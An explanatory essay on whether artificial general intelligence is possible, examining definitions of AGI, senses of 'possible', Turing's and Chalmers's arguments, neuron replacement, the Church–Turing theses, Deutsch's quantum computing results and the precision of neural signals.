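# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible, and whether human intelligence depends on something no machine could have

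## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a built system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, from holding a conversation to planning a project or learning an unfamiliar subject. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since at least 1950 about whether such a system could exist. At its simplest, the disagreement is about whether people can arrange matter so that it thinks. A human brain is a physical object that thinks, so it is hard to see why people could not arrange other matter to think too.

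People who deny that AGI is possible often appeal to a "special ingredient", meaning a property that human thought has, general intelligence needs, and no machine could have. Examples are an immaterial soul and a quantum process inside nerve cells. Others say their argument doesn't need a special ingredient. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe their position as a version of strict materialism, but they hold that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a human being.

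Whether either kind of denial succeeds depends a good deal on what "AGI" and "possible" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Defining AGI by performance

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a test he called the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often guess wrong, whatever goes on inside it.

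The philosopher David Chalmers similarly measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave in *The Singularity* (2010). He thinks consciousness matters, but leaves it out of his definition because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any inner experience. Under this kind of definition, someone can believe that AGI is possible even if no machine will ever feel anything.

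In 2023, Morris and colleagues graded AI systems on both depth (how well a system does a task) and breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their scheme. A pocket calculator has depth without breadth, because it does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It breaks this down into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score. Physical skills are excluded because the aim is to measure mental ability. In October 2025 the paper scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 per cent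 and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Only a full score counts as AGI, because a system could reach 90 per cent and still be unable to retain anything new it learned.

Several critics doubt that any such definition is coherent. François Chollet, whose objection appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without any general ability to reason. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), human cognition is not general either. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks count or how much time and computing power a system may use.

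These are fair complaints about borderline cases, and Chollet's is a good reason to test systems on tasks that are new to them. They matter less to whether artificial general intelligence is possible, because one clear case would settle that. A system that matched a well-educated adult on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be such a case, even if "general" were a poor word for what adults can do.

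The answer also depends on what counts as building a machine. Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering but exclude people born in the usual way. He then noticed that biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which people would not normally call building a thinking machine, so he allowed only digital computers. Chalmers uses a broader definition of AI that includes machines other than computers. Under that definition, AGI might still be possible even if brains were proven to do something no computer can, because engineers might build another kind of device that does the same thing.

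### How high the bar stands

Chalmers asks for a system "at least as intelligent as an average human". Landgrebe and Smith appear to ask for much more in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) interprets the book as requiring a near-perfect emulation of human intelligence at work in the real world. Landgrebe and Smith say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. For self-driving cars, they call for the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides.

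Rapaport replies that people do not meet this standard either. Human drivers predict inexactly and sometimes crash. Human intelligence also spans a range, and a machine only has to fall within that range, not copy any particular brain.

Driving shows how much the choice of standard matters. A car that crashed as often as an average motorist would meet Chalmers's standard for that one task, but both the car and the motorist would fail the stricter standard. An argument that no machine can be perfectly reliable in an unpredictable world could therefore be correct without ruling out AGI in the performance sense.

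Landgrebe and Smith, whom Rapaport criticises, also make an argument that does not depend on requiring machines to perform perfectly. In their 2026 paper they maintain that the models a machine would need for cognitive behaviour in open-ended environments "are not and will not become achievable". If they are right, that is also a reason to doubt that a machine could reach an average human level of performance.

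### Neurons, algorithms and computability

Much of the argument runs through the theory of computation, and a few of its terms recur constantly.

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly through chemicals that cross the small gaps between cells. When the combined effect of these signals is strong enough, the neuron sends an electrical impulse along a fibre to other cells. Learning changes the strength of the connections between neurons. A neuron is more complex than a simple on-off switch. Turing observed that a small error in information about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one.

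An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that somebody could carry out without any insight. Turing explained digital computers by picturing a clerk who has unlimited paper and must follow a rule book exactly. In the machine, a store replaces the paper and the rule book, an "executive unit" performs the individual operations, and a "control" ensures they happen correctly and in the right order.

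A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can do whatever any other Turing machine does if given a description of it. In practice, one digital computer with the right program and enough storage and time can do the work of any other.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it in a finite number of steps. Some precisely stated problems are not computable. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that applies H to D itself, then runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D in both cases,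 so no such H exists.

One popular definition of AGI is a system that can solve any problem. Majumdar points out that no algorithm could meet this definition, because none can solve every instance of the halting problem. Nobody has shown that people can either, so the definition requires more than people are known to be able to do. A machine's failure to meet it wouldn't show that machines lack an ability people have.

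The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. A brain may not be following such a procedure, so concluding that a computer could simulate a brain requires a stronger claim. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a universal computer can simulate the behaviour of any finite physical system as closely as one likes. The two theses are easy to confuse, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* (Topper, 2023) lists both as versions of a single thesis.

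### Four senses of "possible"

When somebody calls AGI impossible, the obstacle they have in mind could be any of four.

| Sense of "possible" | What would stand in the way | Something that fails in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| Logically consistent | A contradiction | A program that solves the halting problem |
| Permitted by physics | A law of nature | A perpetual motion machine |
| Achievable by people with finite time and resources | Cost, time or difficulty beyond any human effort | Simulating a brain atom by atom, in Topper's judgement |
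| Achievable with present methods | The lack of a known technique | In 1950, a computer with the storage Turing wanted |

The senses become stricter down the table. Physics permits everything people can build today, and many things they can't.

If brains are physical systems, then physics permits a physical system to have human-level general intelligence, because human brains already have it. Whether people could build such a system is a separate question, which the existence of brains does not answer. Atom-by-atom simulation of a brain illustrates the difference. It is possible in principle if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, but Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶ and note that nobody can measure their starting state. A coarser simulation might need far less, but nobody knows how much less.

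Landgrebe and Smith's claim shifts between these senses. They call AGI "mathematically impossible", and Rapaport reports that their book offers the halting problem as a model of what they mean. He finds no comparable proof in the book, only evidence that no existing mathematics can model a brain, which bears on present methods. In their 2026 paper, they grant that the dynamics of a complex system might be computable once known, but deny that anyone can come to know them. That puts the dispute in the third row of the table, which covers things physics may permit but people may never manage to do. This is still a strong claim, but it needs some kind of support other than a theorem.

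Turing addressed the fourth sense by asking about "imaginable computers" rather than the ones then available. The machine at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, and he thought that playing the imitation game well would take up to a billion, some 6,000 times as many. Ordinary computers have long been able to store more than that. He worried more about the programming. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write the program, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

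When AGI might arrive is a separate question from whether it is possible. Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He made this conditional on nothing stopping people from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a decision not to build AGI could prevent it without making it any less possible. A failed forecast is primarily evidence about timing, and only indirectly about possibility.

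### Turing's nine objections

Turing's paper answers nine objections to machine thought, and five of them already name a special ingredient.

- **The soul.** God gave immortal souls to people and not to machines, and thinking is the work of the soul. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine.
- **An intellect without limits.** Mathematical logic shows that every machine must fail on certain questions, and the human mind supposedly escapes this. Turing answered that nobody had proved that it does.
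- **Felt emotion.** The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not equate machine with brain until a machine wrote a sonnet out of emotions it actually felt. Turing thought that this standard, taken strictly, would leave each of us unable to know that anyone else thinks.
- **Continuous nerves.** The nervous system varies smoothly, while digital computers move in steps. Turing replied that a digital machine could still give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it could imitate a slightly inexact continuous machine by choosing at random among values near 3.14.
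- **Extrasensory perception.** A telepath might guess 130 cards out of 400 where a machine managed 104. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming", a view few scientists would now share, and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

The other four objections don't name an ingredient that machines lack. One is the hope that machines cannot think, because the consequences would be dreadful if they could. Another is a long list of things machines will supposedly never do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected that people were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. A third comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that her lack of evidence that machines could originate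 things did not show that they couldn't, and that machines often surprised him.

The last of the four, the argument from informality of behaviour, has held up best. It says that people are not machines because no rule book could tell a person what to do in every situation. Turing separated rules that a person consciously follows from laws of nature that govern the body. A lack of such rules does not show that there are no such laws, and neither would a failure to find the laws. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. The program was computable, yet he thought an observer could not recover it from its behaviour. This answers the objection as people put it in 1950, but it is a weaker reply to Landgrebe and Smith, who accept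 that the brain is wholly material and doubt only that anyone could find the model.

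## The argument that general machine intelligence must be possible

Several people have argued from the example of the human brain that AGI is possible, and their arguments differ in how much they assume and how much they establish.

### Three versions

Chalmers gives the most careful version in his 2010 paper and calls it the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He has three premises:

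1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Calling the brain a machine in this sense doesn't imply that anybody designed it or that it is a computer. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, and he sees no sign in biology or physics that the brain is an exception.

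He gives two arguments for the premise about emulation. The first is that if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, computers could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, and he sees no limit to this progress. The first argument shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, so only the second bears on whether people will manage it before long.

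Chalmers describes one way to emulate a brain. Technicians would freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons are and how they connect. They would then load this information into a computer model that already simulated the behaviour of neurons accurately. Knowledge of how living neurons behave would have to come from another source, because the frozen layers would show only the wiring.

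Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so the premise that an emulation would be AI is close to true by definition. An emulation of an average adult would converse, plan and learn about as well as that adult.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, which is his version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. He concludes that some program could do what a brain does, given enough time and memory. He also thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been, and he blamed this on bad philosophy rather than the laws of physics.

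*Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's essay, says that he could have left out universality and just pointed out that the brain has general intelligence. That would be enough to suggest that some machine could have it too. Universality adds the claim that an ordinary computer with the right program could. The argument from the brain alone reaches a weaker conclusion but is harder to refute, because it would still hold if brains turned out to do something no computer can.

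Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another version in the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, they reason that physics permits intelligence because the brain produces it, so engineers "can probably eventually" invent a machine that produces it too. The last step rests on the history of science, so it is only probable.

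Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is vitalism, the belief that living things contain something beyond ordinary matter. Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, thought the growth of plants from seeds was "infinitely different" from anything a chance collection of atoms could produce. Friedrich Wöhler had already made urea, a component of urine, by purely chemical means in 1828. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that some historians give Wöhler only a small part in the decline of vitalism, but the decline itself is not in doubt. They think people who find intelligence too impressive to be mechanical are repeating Kelvin's mistake.

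This history is good evidence that living things run on ordinary physics, but weaker evidence that engineers can reproduce whatever living things do. No biologist now thinks a tree contains a vital force, but nobody can assemble a tree from chemicals. A list of former mysteries is also bound to favour science, because it leaves out the problems scientists haven't solved.

### What someone who disagrees can reject

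All three versions of the argument fit the same conditional form. If the brain is wholly physical, a built system can reproduce its relevant workings, and reproducing them gives general intelligence, then AGI is possible in principle. If people could also do this with finite time and resources, then they can build AGI. Anyone who denies that people can build AGI has to reject at least one of these four conditions. The argument doesn't imply when AGI will be built or require that the brain be a computer.

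**The brain is wholly physical.** Dualists reject this. Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness, but he doesn't think his kind of dualism is an obstacle to AI. Dualism would be an obstacle only if a nonphysical process changed what the brain does and nobody could emulate or create that process artificially. He sees little evidence for such a process, though he does not regard the matter as "entirely settled" while people know so little about the brain.

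**A built system can reproduce the workings of human intelligence.** The philosopher J. R. Lucas disputed this in 1961, arguing from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought.

**Reproducing them gives intelligence.** The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. This objection does not apply if intelligence is defined by performance. Other critics worry that an emulated brain would lack a body and a culture. Chalmers answered in 2012 that engineers could give it a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well, which would require more computing power.

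Landgrebe and Smith are doubtful for a different reason. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. This is true, but a living brain can't either. People get by because they respond to surprises tolerably well, and an emulation would only need to do the same.

**People could build a machine with general intelligence.** Landgrebe and Smith object mainly to this premise, claiming that nobody could obtain an adequate model of the brain.

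Rejecting one of these claims avoids the argument's conclusion but doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Even if nobody could ever emulate a brain, engineers might still build a general intelligence with a different design, much as they built aircraft without copying birds' wings in detail. Proving that AGI is impossible would require ruling out those other designs too.

### What a special ingredient would have to be

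An ingredient would make AGI impossible only if it met three conditions:

- Human brains have it.
- General intelligence depends on it.
- No built system could have it, or have a substitute that does the same job.

In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by finding winning moves in a very different way. Kasparov had a real way of seeing the chessboard that Deep Blue lacked, but the computer didn't need it to win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a human trait that is hard to copy need not keep machines from matching people. However, chess is a narrow task, and finding a substitute for a human trait there doesn't guarantee a substitute for every human ability.

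People who reject the idea that the mind is a computer program do not always claim that all three conditions hold. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that computation is a description observers apply to physical systems, as a map describes a landscape. They think consciousness depends on the self-organising, metabolic processes of certain physical systems and could have causal power of its own. If it does, and if general intelligence needs what it contributes, a program running on a digital computer might never match a person. But Bishop and Nasuto explicitly leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness, and they do not claim that no built system could have the ingredient. Even if they are right, engineers might build AGI out of something other than a conventional computer.

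### Machines that are not computers

Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus in much the same way, since his definition of AI is not limited to computers. Penrose thinks that human thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that these processes occur in a physical brain. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, but his view allows for a mechanical brain that works in another way, for example through networks of simple connected units. Chalmers argues that in both cases engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same process.

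The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. He maintained that human minds can do more than any Turing machine, that AI cannot, and that a system without this ability could never create one that has it. Chalmers replied that if people are natural systems with such powers, then some natural processes must produce them, and he saw no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use the same processes. Even an ordinary computer might help to build such a system. The mathematics of computation limits what a computer can work out from digital inputs and its own resources, but it doesn't stop a computer from sending instructions to laboratory equipment, which might then assemble a device that does something no computer can.

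The reply works against Penrose because he treats the extra process as part of nature, but it would not work against someone who thought the mind was not a mechanism at all, and Lucas's claim about "any machine" can be read that way. Accepting it also means giving up something many supporters of AGI care about. If Penrose were right, AGI would be possible, but no digital computer could provide it, however large or well trained. And although the reply shows that engineers could in principle use a natural process, they would still have to identify the process and learn to control it.

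### Copies, replaced neurons and grown tissue

If the brain is wholly physical, an atom-for-atom copy of an adult human would be as intelligent as the original. Chalmers discusses such a twin when he asks what makes someone the same person over time, and he assumes that it would have the same conscious states as the original. Someone who accepts that the copy would be intelligent, but still thinks that no built thing could be, has to say either that nobody could ever assemble it, which is a claim about what people can do, or that it would not count as a machine, which is a decision about how to use the word. Showing that such a copy is possible in principle does not show that anyone could build one, and nobody knows how to put that many atoms in the right places.

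Replacing a brain one neuron at a time is a sharper test. In Chalmers's version, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns the neuron's behaviour and connections, and then takes its place. This repeats until no neurons remain. If each device gives exactly the outputs that its neuron would have given for the same inputs, and other devices do the same for any other cells that matter, then the neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway. They therefore fire as they would have, and the person goes on talking and acting as before. At the end, a wholly artificial device behaves just as the person would have, which makes it an AGI by a performance definition.

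Somebody who denies that AGI is possible cannot easily say that intelligence was lost during the replacement, because behaviour did not change at any step. They have to say that the replacement devices could not exist. Chalmers accepts that the argument could fail here: if a neuron responds to its inputs in a way that no computer can simulate, then no set of computational parts could replace the brain. The thought experiment therefore assumes, but does not prove, that devices can reproduce the workings of neurons. It is useful because it turns a dispute about minds into one about cells, which biologists can investigate. Anyone who accepts the rest of the story but still denies that AGI is possible has to find a neuron, or some other part of the brain, that does something no built device could match.

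Chalmers mainly uses neuron replacement to argue about consciousness. He reasons that as devices replaced a person's neurons, the person's consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. He finds it extremely unlikely that replacing one tiny part would make it vanish. He also finds gradual fading implausible, because the person would be badly wrong about their own experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that consciousness would probably stay. The point about intelligence concerns only what the final device could do, so it does not depend on this conclusion.

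Biologists can already grow small pieces of human brain tissue from stem cells. If they one day grew a piece that could hold a conversation and learn a trade, whether it counted as artificial would depend on the definition. By Chalmers's rough criterion, a system is biological if it is based on DNA. He counts a brain with nonbiological implants as artificial, but thinks it is not obvious that a wholly biological enhanced brain should count. On this view, the grown tissue's status would be doubtful, but the same tissue joined to silicon chips would probably qualify. Turing's restriction to digital computers would exclude the tissue.

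If the tissue counts as AGI, the claim that AGI is possible becomes rather easy to establish, since parents already produce general intelligence by biological means. If it doesn't count, "no machine can think" may come to mean only that nothing can think unless it contains living cells. That would be a surprising and important fact about materials, but engineers could still use living cells as components, and a built system could then have an ingredient found only in living cells.

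### Who has to prove what

A sceptic may object that this way of arguing shifts the burden of proof. Supporters of AGI ask their opponents to name something that intelligence requires and machines can't have, then treat a failure to answer as a concession. But nobody knows in detail how brains produce intelligence, so nobody can be expected to list everything it requires.

Chalmers set out his premises one by one to put some pressure on his opponents. Anybody who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false, and readers could judge the consequences of denying it. By his own account in 2012, this only partly worked. He counted seven commentators as wholehearted sceptics about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and only three of them had engaged with his arguments in detail. He says that opponents of the intelligence explosion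 must identify an obstacle to it, but that supporters must also make the case that there isn't one.

Anyone who says that AGI is impossible is making a claim about every machine that could ever be built, and needs a reason for it. Someone who says only that nobody has yet shown AGI to be possible doesn't need to name an ingredient of human intelligence that machines must lack. Supporters of the view that AGI is possible can point out that at least one kind of physical object, the human brain, is generally intelligent. This is evidence but not proof, because the brain might not be wholly physical, and people might not be able to reproduce what it does.

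Yudkowsky and Soares compare ignorance about the brain to ignorance about how a hidden coin landed. That ignorance is a fact about the observer and doesn't make the coin itself mysterious. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers that science can't explain the brain because scientists don't yet understand it. But by the same reasoning, ignorance about the brain is no reason to think it will be easy to copy.

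### From possible to feasible

A more serious objection is that the argument shows only what is possible in principle. Deutsch's claim holds "given enough time and memory", and he sets no limit on either, so it would hold even if a simulation needed more memory than the matter on Earth could provide. Landgrebe and Smith's point about missing equations and starting conditions is a similar objection.

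Chalmers does claim that emulation is feasible, so the objection applies to him more directly. He allows that a lack of resources might stop people from building AI even though they had the capacity. In a footnote, he concedes that the line is blurry between a shortage that prevents people from using a capacity and one that means they never had it. If emulating a brain took more energy than humanity could ever collect, it would be odd to say that people had the capacity to do it and only lacked the resources.

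Chalmers's better reply is that an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so it can leave out any detail that doesn't affect them. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon, and Chalmers answered with a rough timetable. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the overall layout of the brain, and a century after that for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and not science.

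If a simulation can be approximate, it also has less need for an exact starting state. It might need a person's precise condition today to predict what they will say next Tuesday, but to be intelligent it would only need to start from some condition that a working human brain could be in. Similarly, a small error in today's measurements can ruin a weather model's forecast for next month, but the model still produces realistic weather. This comparison does not answer Landgrebe and Smith's doubt, because a weather model needs roughly the right equations, and they deny that anyone will find adequate equations for the brain. Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation could safely leave out, so estimates of the resources it would need are partly guesswork.

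### Whether people are clever enough

AGI may also be possible and affordable, but people may not be clever enough to invent it. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers similarly considers whether people might be able to create intelligence up to the human level but no higher. He does not find this very plausible, but he does not rule it out.

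In reply to Aleksander, Chalmers points out that people can make things they don't understand. Engineers could copy a brain by brute force, then experiment on the copy to work out how it functions. Machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route unlike the human one. Natural evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding involved, though how much luck this took is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers already grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. These methods reduce what designers need to know, but they still have to find a procedure that works.

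Deutsch is more optimistic. He argues that because people can create new explanations and apes can't, the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer "cannot be all that difficult" and that only a single idea may be missing. This inference seems too quick, because those differences act on an ape brain that had already taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Engineers start without such a brain, so they also have to supply what it provides.

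The claim that people are not clever enough to build AGI has to apply to future researchers as well as current ones. Researchers build on earlier work, collaborate in large groups, and use computers to do things that none of them could do alone. To show that people will never build AGI, a sceptic would need a reason to think that these efforts would fail however long they continued.

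## Whether a computer can reproduce what a brain does

Replacing a brain neuron by neuron would work only if some device could do what a neuron does. Many people who expect AGI assume that a digital computer could be that device, but Turing never proved this. Whether one could depends on what the laws of physics allow and on how much of a brain's detail matters to its behaviour.

### Procedures and physical systems

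The original Church–Turing thesis is about people following rules with pencil and paper. The main evidence is that several mathematicians in the 1930s defined "computable" in ways that looked unrelated, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Nobody has found a counterexample since. But those mathematicians were trying to describe what a human clerk can do, so their agreement is little evidence of what a river or a nerve cell can do.

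Philosophers have often confused the Church-Turing thesis with broader claims about what machines can compute. John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* objects that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support such claims. Church's thesis covers anything that somebody can describe precisely enough as a set of steps, and whether the brain can be described that way is a question for physics and biology. An earlier version of the entry finds the same mistake in several well-known books, including one in which Daniel Dennett credits Turing with proving that his universal machine can compute whatever any computer can, though Turing proved this only for other Turing machines.

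Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, extended the argument to machines in 1980. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that meets four conditions. Among other things, the device's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size, and signals can't travel between them faster than some maximum speed. His proof covers machines that work in separate steps, so it doesn't apply to a brain, where voltages vary smoothly.

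In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) distinguish three strengths of the physical thesis. The modest version says that no physical computing device can compute more than a Turing machine. The bold version, which is the usual physical Church–Turing thesis, extends this claim to every finite physical system. The "super-bold" version adds that a Turing machine can compute the answer to every physical question about a system.

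Simulating a brain doesn't require the super-bold version to be true. A computer can imitate any program step by step, even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might be able to simulate a brain even if no general method could tell whether that brain would ever think of a particular tune.

This matters because the most striking recent results challenge only the super-bold version. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible material, whether it has a "spectral gap", meaning a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof uses an artificial, infinitely large grid of atoms, whereas a brain is finite. Even for such a material, a simulation could still follow its behaviour from moment to moment.

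Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold version is false in the actual universe, but they think it is too early to call it true. Chalmers's argument could also survive if the thesis failed outside the brain. For example, if matter near a black hole did something no computer could simulate, a brain would be no harder to simulate.

### What Deutsch proved in 1985

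The bold version owes much of its influence to Deutsch's 1985 paper, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The paper states, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect in Deutsch's sense if its possible outputs have exactly the same probabilities as the results of experiments on the real system.

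An ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard in classical physics, because a classical object can be in a continuous range of states, while a Turing machine has only a countable list of possible inputs. Deutsch therefore designed, on paper, a quantum computer with a small processor and an unlimited memory of two-state units. It needs only eight operations beyond those of an ordinary Turing machine, and each of the eight acts on a single unit. He sketched a proof that programs built from these operations can transform any finite number of units in any way quantum theory allows, to any accuracy short of perfection.

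He then considered realistic systems, which always exchange some heat and information with their surroundings. For these he argued that the computer could achieve perfect simulation, provided the system's state has a finite number of dimensions. (A two-state unit has two dimensions, and a pair of such units has four.)

Deutsch did not prove that everything in nature is like this, and he wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists better understand the universe's states and dynamics. He offered one piece of supporting evidence from black hole physics, which implies that a region with surface area *A* can hold only a finite number of distinguishable states, *N* = exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*), where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *G* is the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about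 10⁶⁸. The number of states is finite, so Deutsch's result would apply, but no practical computer could work with a description of that size.

Deutsch was more confident in his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, saying that the universality of computation "follows from the known laws of physics". But known physics is incomplete, and Landgrebe and Smith are right to call the principle a conjecture rather than a theorem.

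The principle is still a conjecture, and evidence can count against it. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody could check infinitely many programs to show that none of them can simulate a particular object. Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy, which physicists test through the more specific theories that obey it. If a theory passed demanding tests and implied that some device could solve the halting problem, physicists would have good reason to give up the principle, but no such theory exists so far.

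### Why quantum mechanics is computable

Ordinary computers can in principle simulate quantum mechanics. The calculations are quite simple, but there can be an enormous number of them.

Quantum mechanics describes a single two-state unit, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down, with two complex numbers called amplitudes. Squaring the size of each amplitude gives the probability of seeing that result. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. A physical change replaces these amplitudes with new ones, which a person with enough paper could calculate by multiplication and addition. For example, one of Deutsch's operations gives (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 ≈ 0.99 and (0.8 − 0.6)/√2 ≈ 0.14, so the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02.

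Two units need four amplitudes, one for each combination of up and down, and *n* units need 2ⁿ. Fifty units need 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ complex numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred units would need about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation grows exponentially, but a Turing machine can perform every step. Deutsch showed that his quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. It can do some tasks faster, but it can't solve the halting problem.

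A simulation can also need far less than the full description. If the units don't influence one another in a distinctively quantum way, a computer can track each one separately, and fifty units need only a hundred amplitudes. Models of neurons leave out quantum states altogether and use average quantities such as voltages and chemical concentrations. Whether these models omit something that brains rely on is an empirical question.

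Quantum randomness seems to be a better candidate for something computers can't do. An endless random sequence of digits is almost certain to be one that no program could generate. But a computer can calculate the probabilities and choose outcomes with a random-number generator, and an attached device that measures a quantum process could supply real quantum randomness if needed. Randomness would make a brain hard to simulate only if the brain did better with true random numbers than with good imitations, and nobody has shown that any brain does.

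Deutsch also describes an effect that no classical system can reproduce, even approximately. The results from two entangled particles can match more closely than those from any two separate classical objects that don't communicate. A single program can still calculate these results, because it can hold the state of both particles at once.

The general rules of quantum theory restrict how a state can change, but they don't require the numbers that govern the change to be computable. A universe could obey those rules and still have an uncomputable number built into one of its forces. Physicists haven't found such a force. Penrose thinks an undiscovered, uncomputable process goes beyond present quantum theory, so his position depends on new physics.

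### Smooth signals and noisy cells

A neuron's voltage can take any value within a range, while a computer stores each value with a fixed number of digits. Measurements of neurons strengthen Turing's reply to this objection, because they show that a neuron can use only a few digits of precision.

A typical neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, rests at about −70 millivolts and fires at around −50, which gives it a working range of 20 millivolts. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (London et al., 2010) estimated from recordings in rats that voltages vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in either direction for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. If the noise is 2.5 millivolts either way, two voltages must be about 5 millivolts apart to be reliably distinguishable, so the range contains only four usable levels, which carry two bits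 of information. Even if the noise were ten times smaller, there would be 40 levels, or a little over five bits.

Averaging over many cells can improve on this. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent signals, so averaging ten billion neurons would reduce it by a factor of 100,000 and add about 17 bits, for a total of 19. This estimate is very generous, because neurons share much of their noise and no brain process is known to average so many of them. A computer's standard 32-bit number would still be precise enough. Over a range of 20 millivolts, it can represent differences of about five trillionths of a volt.

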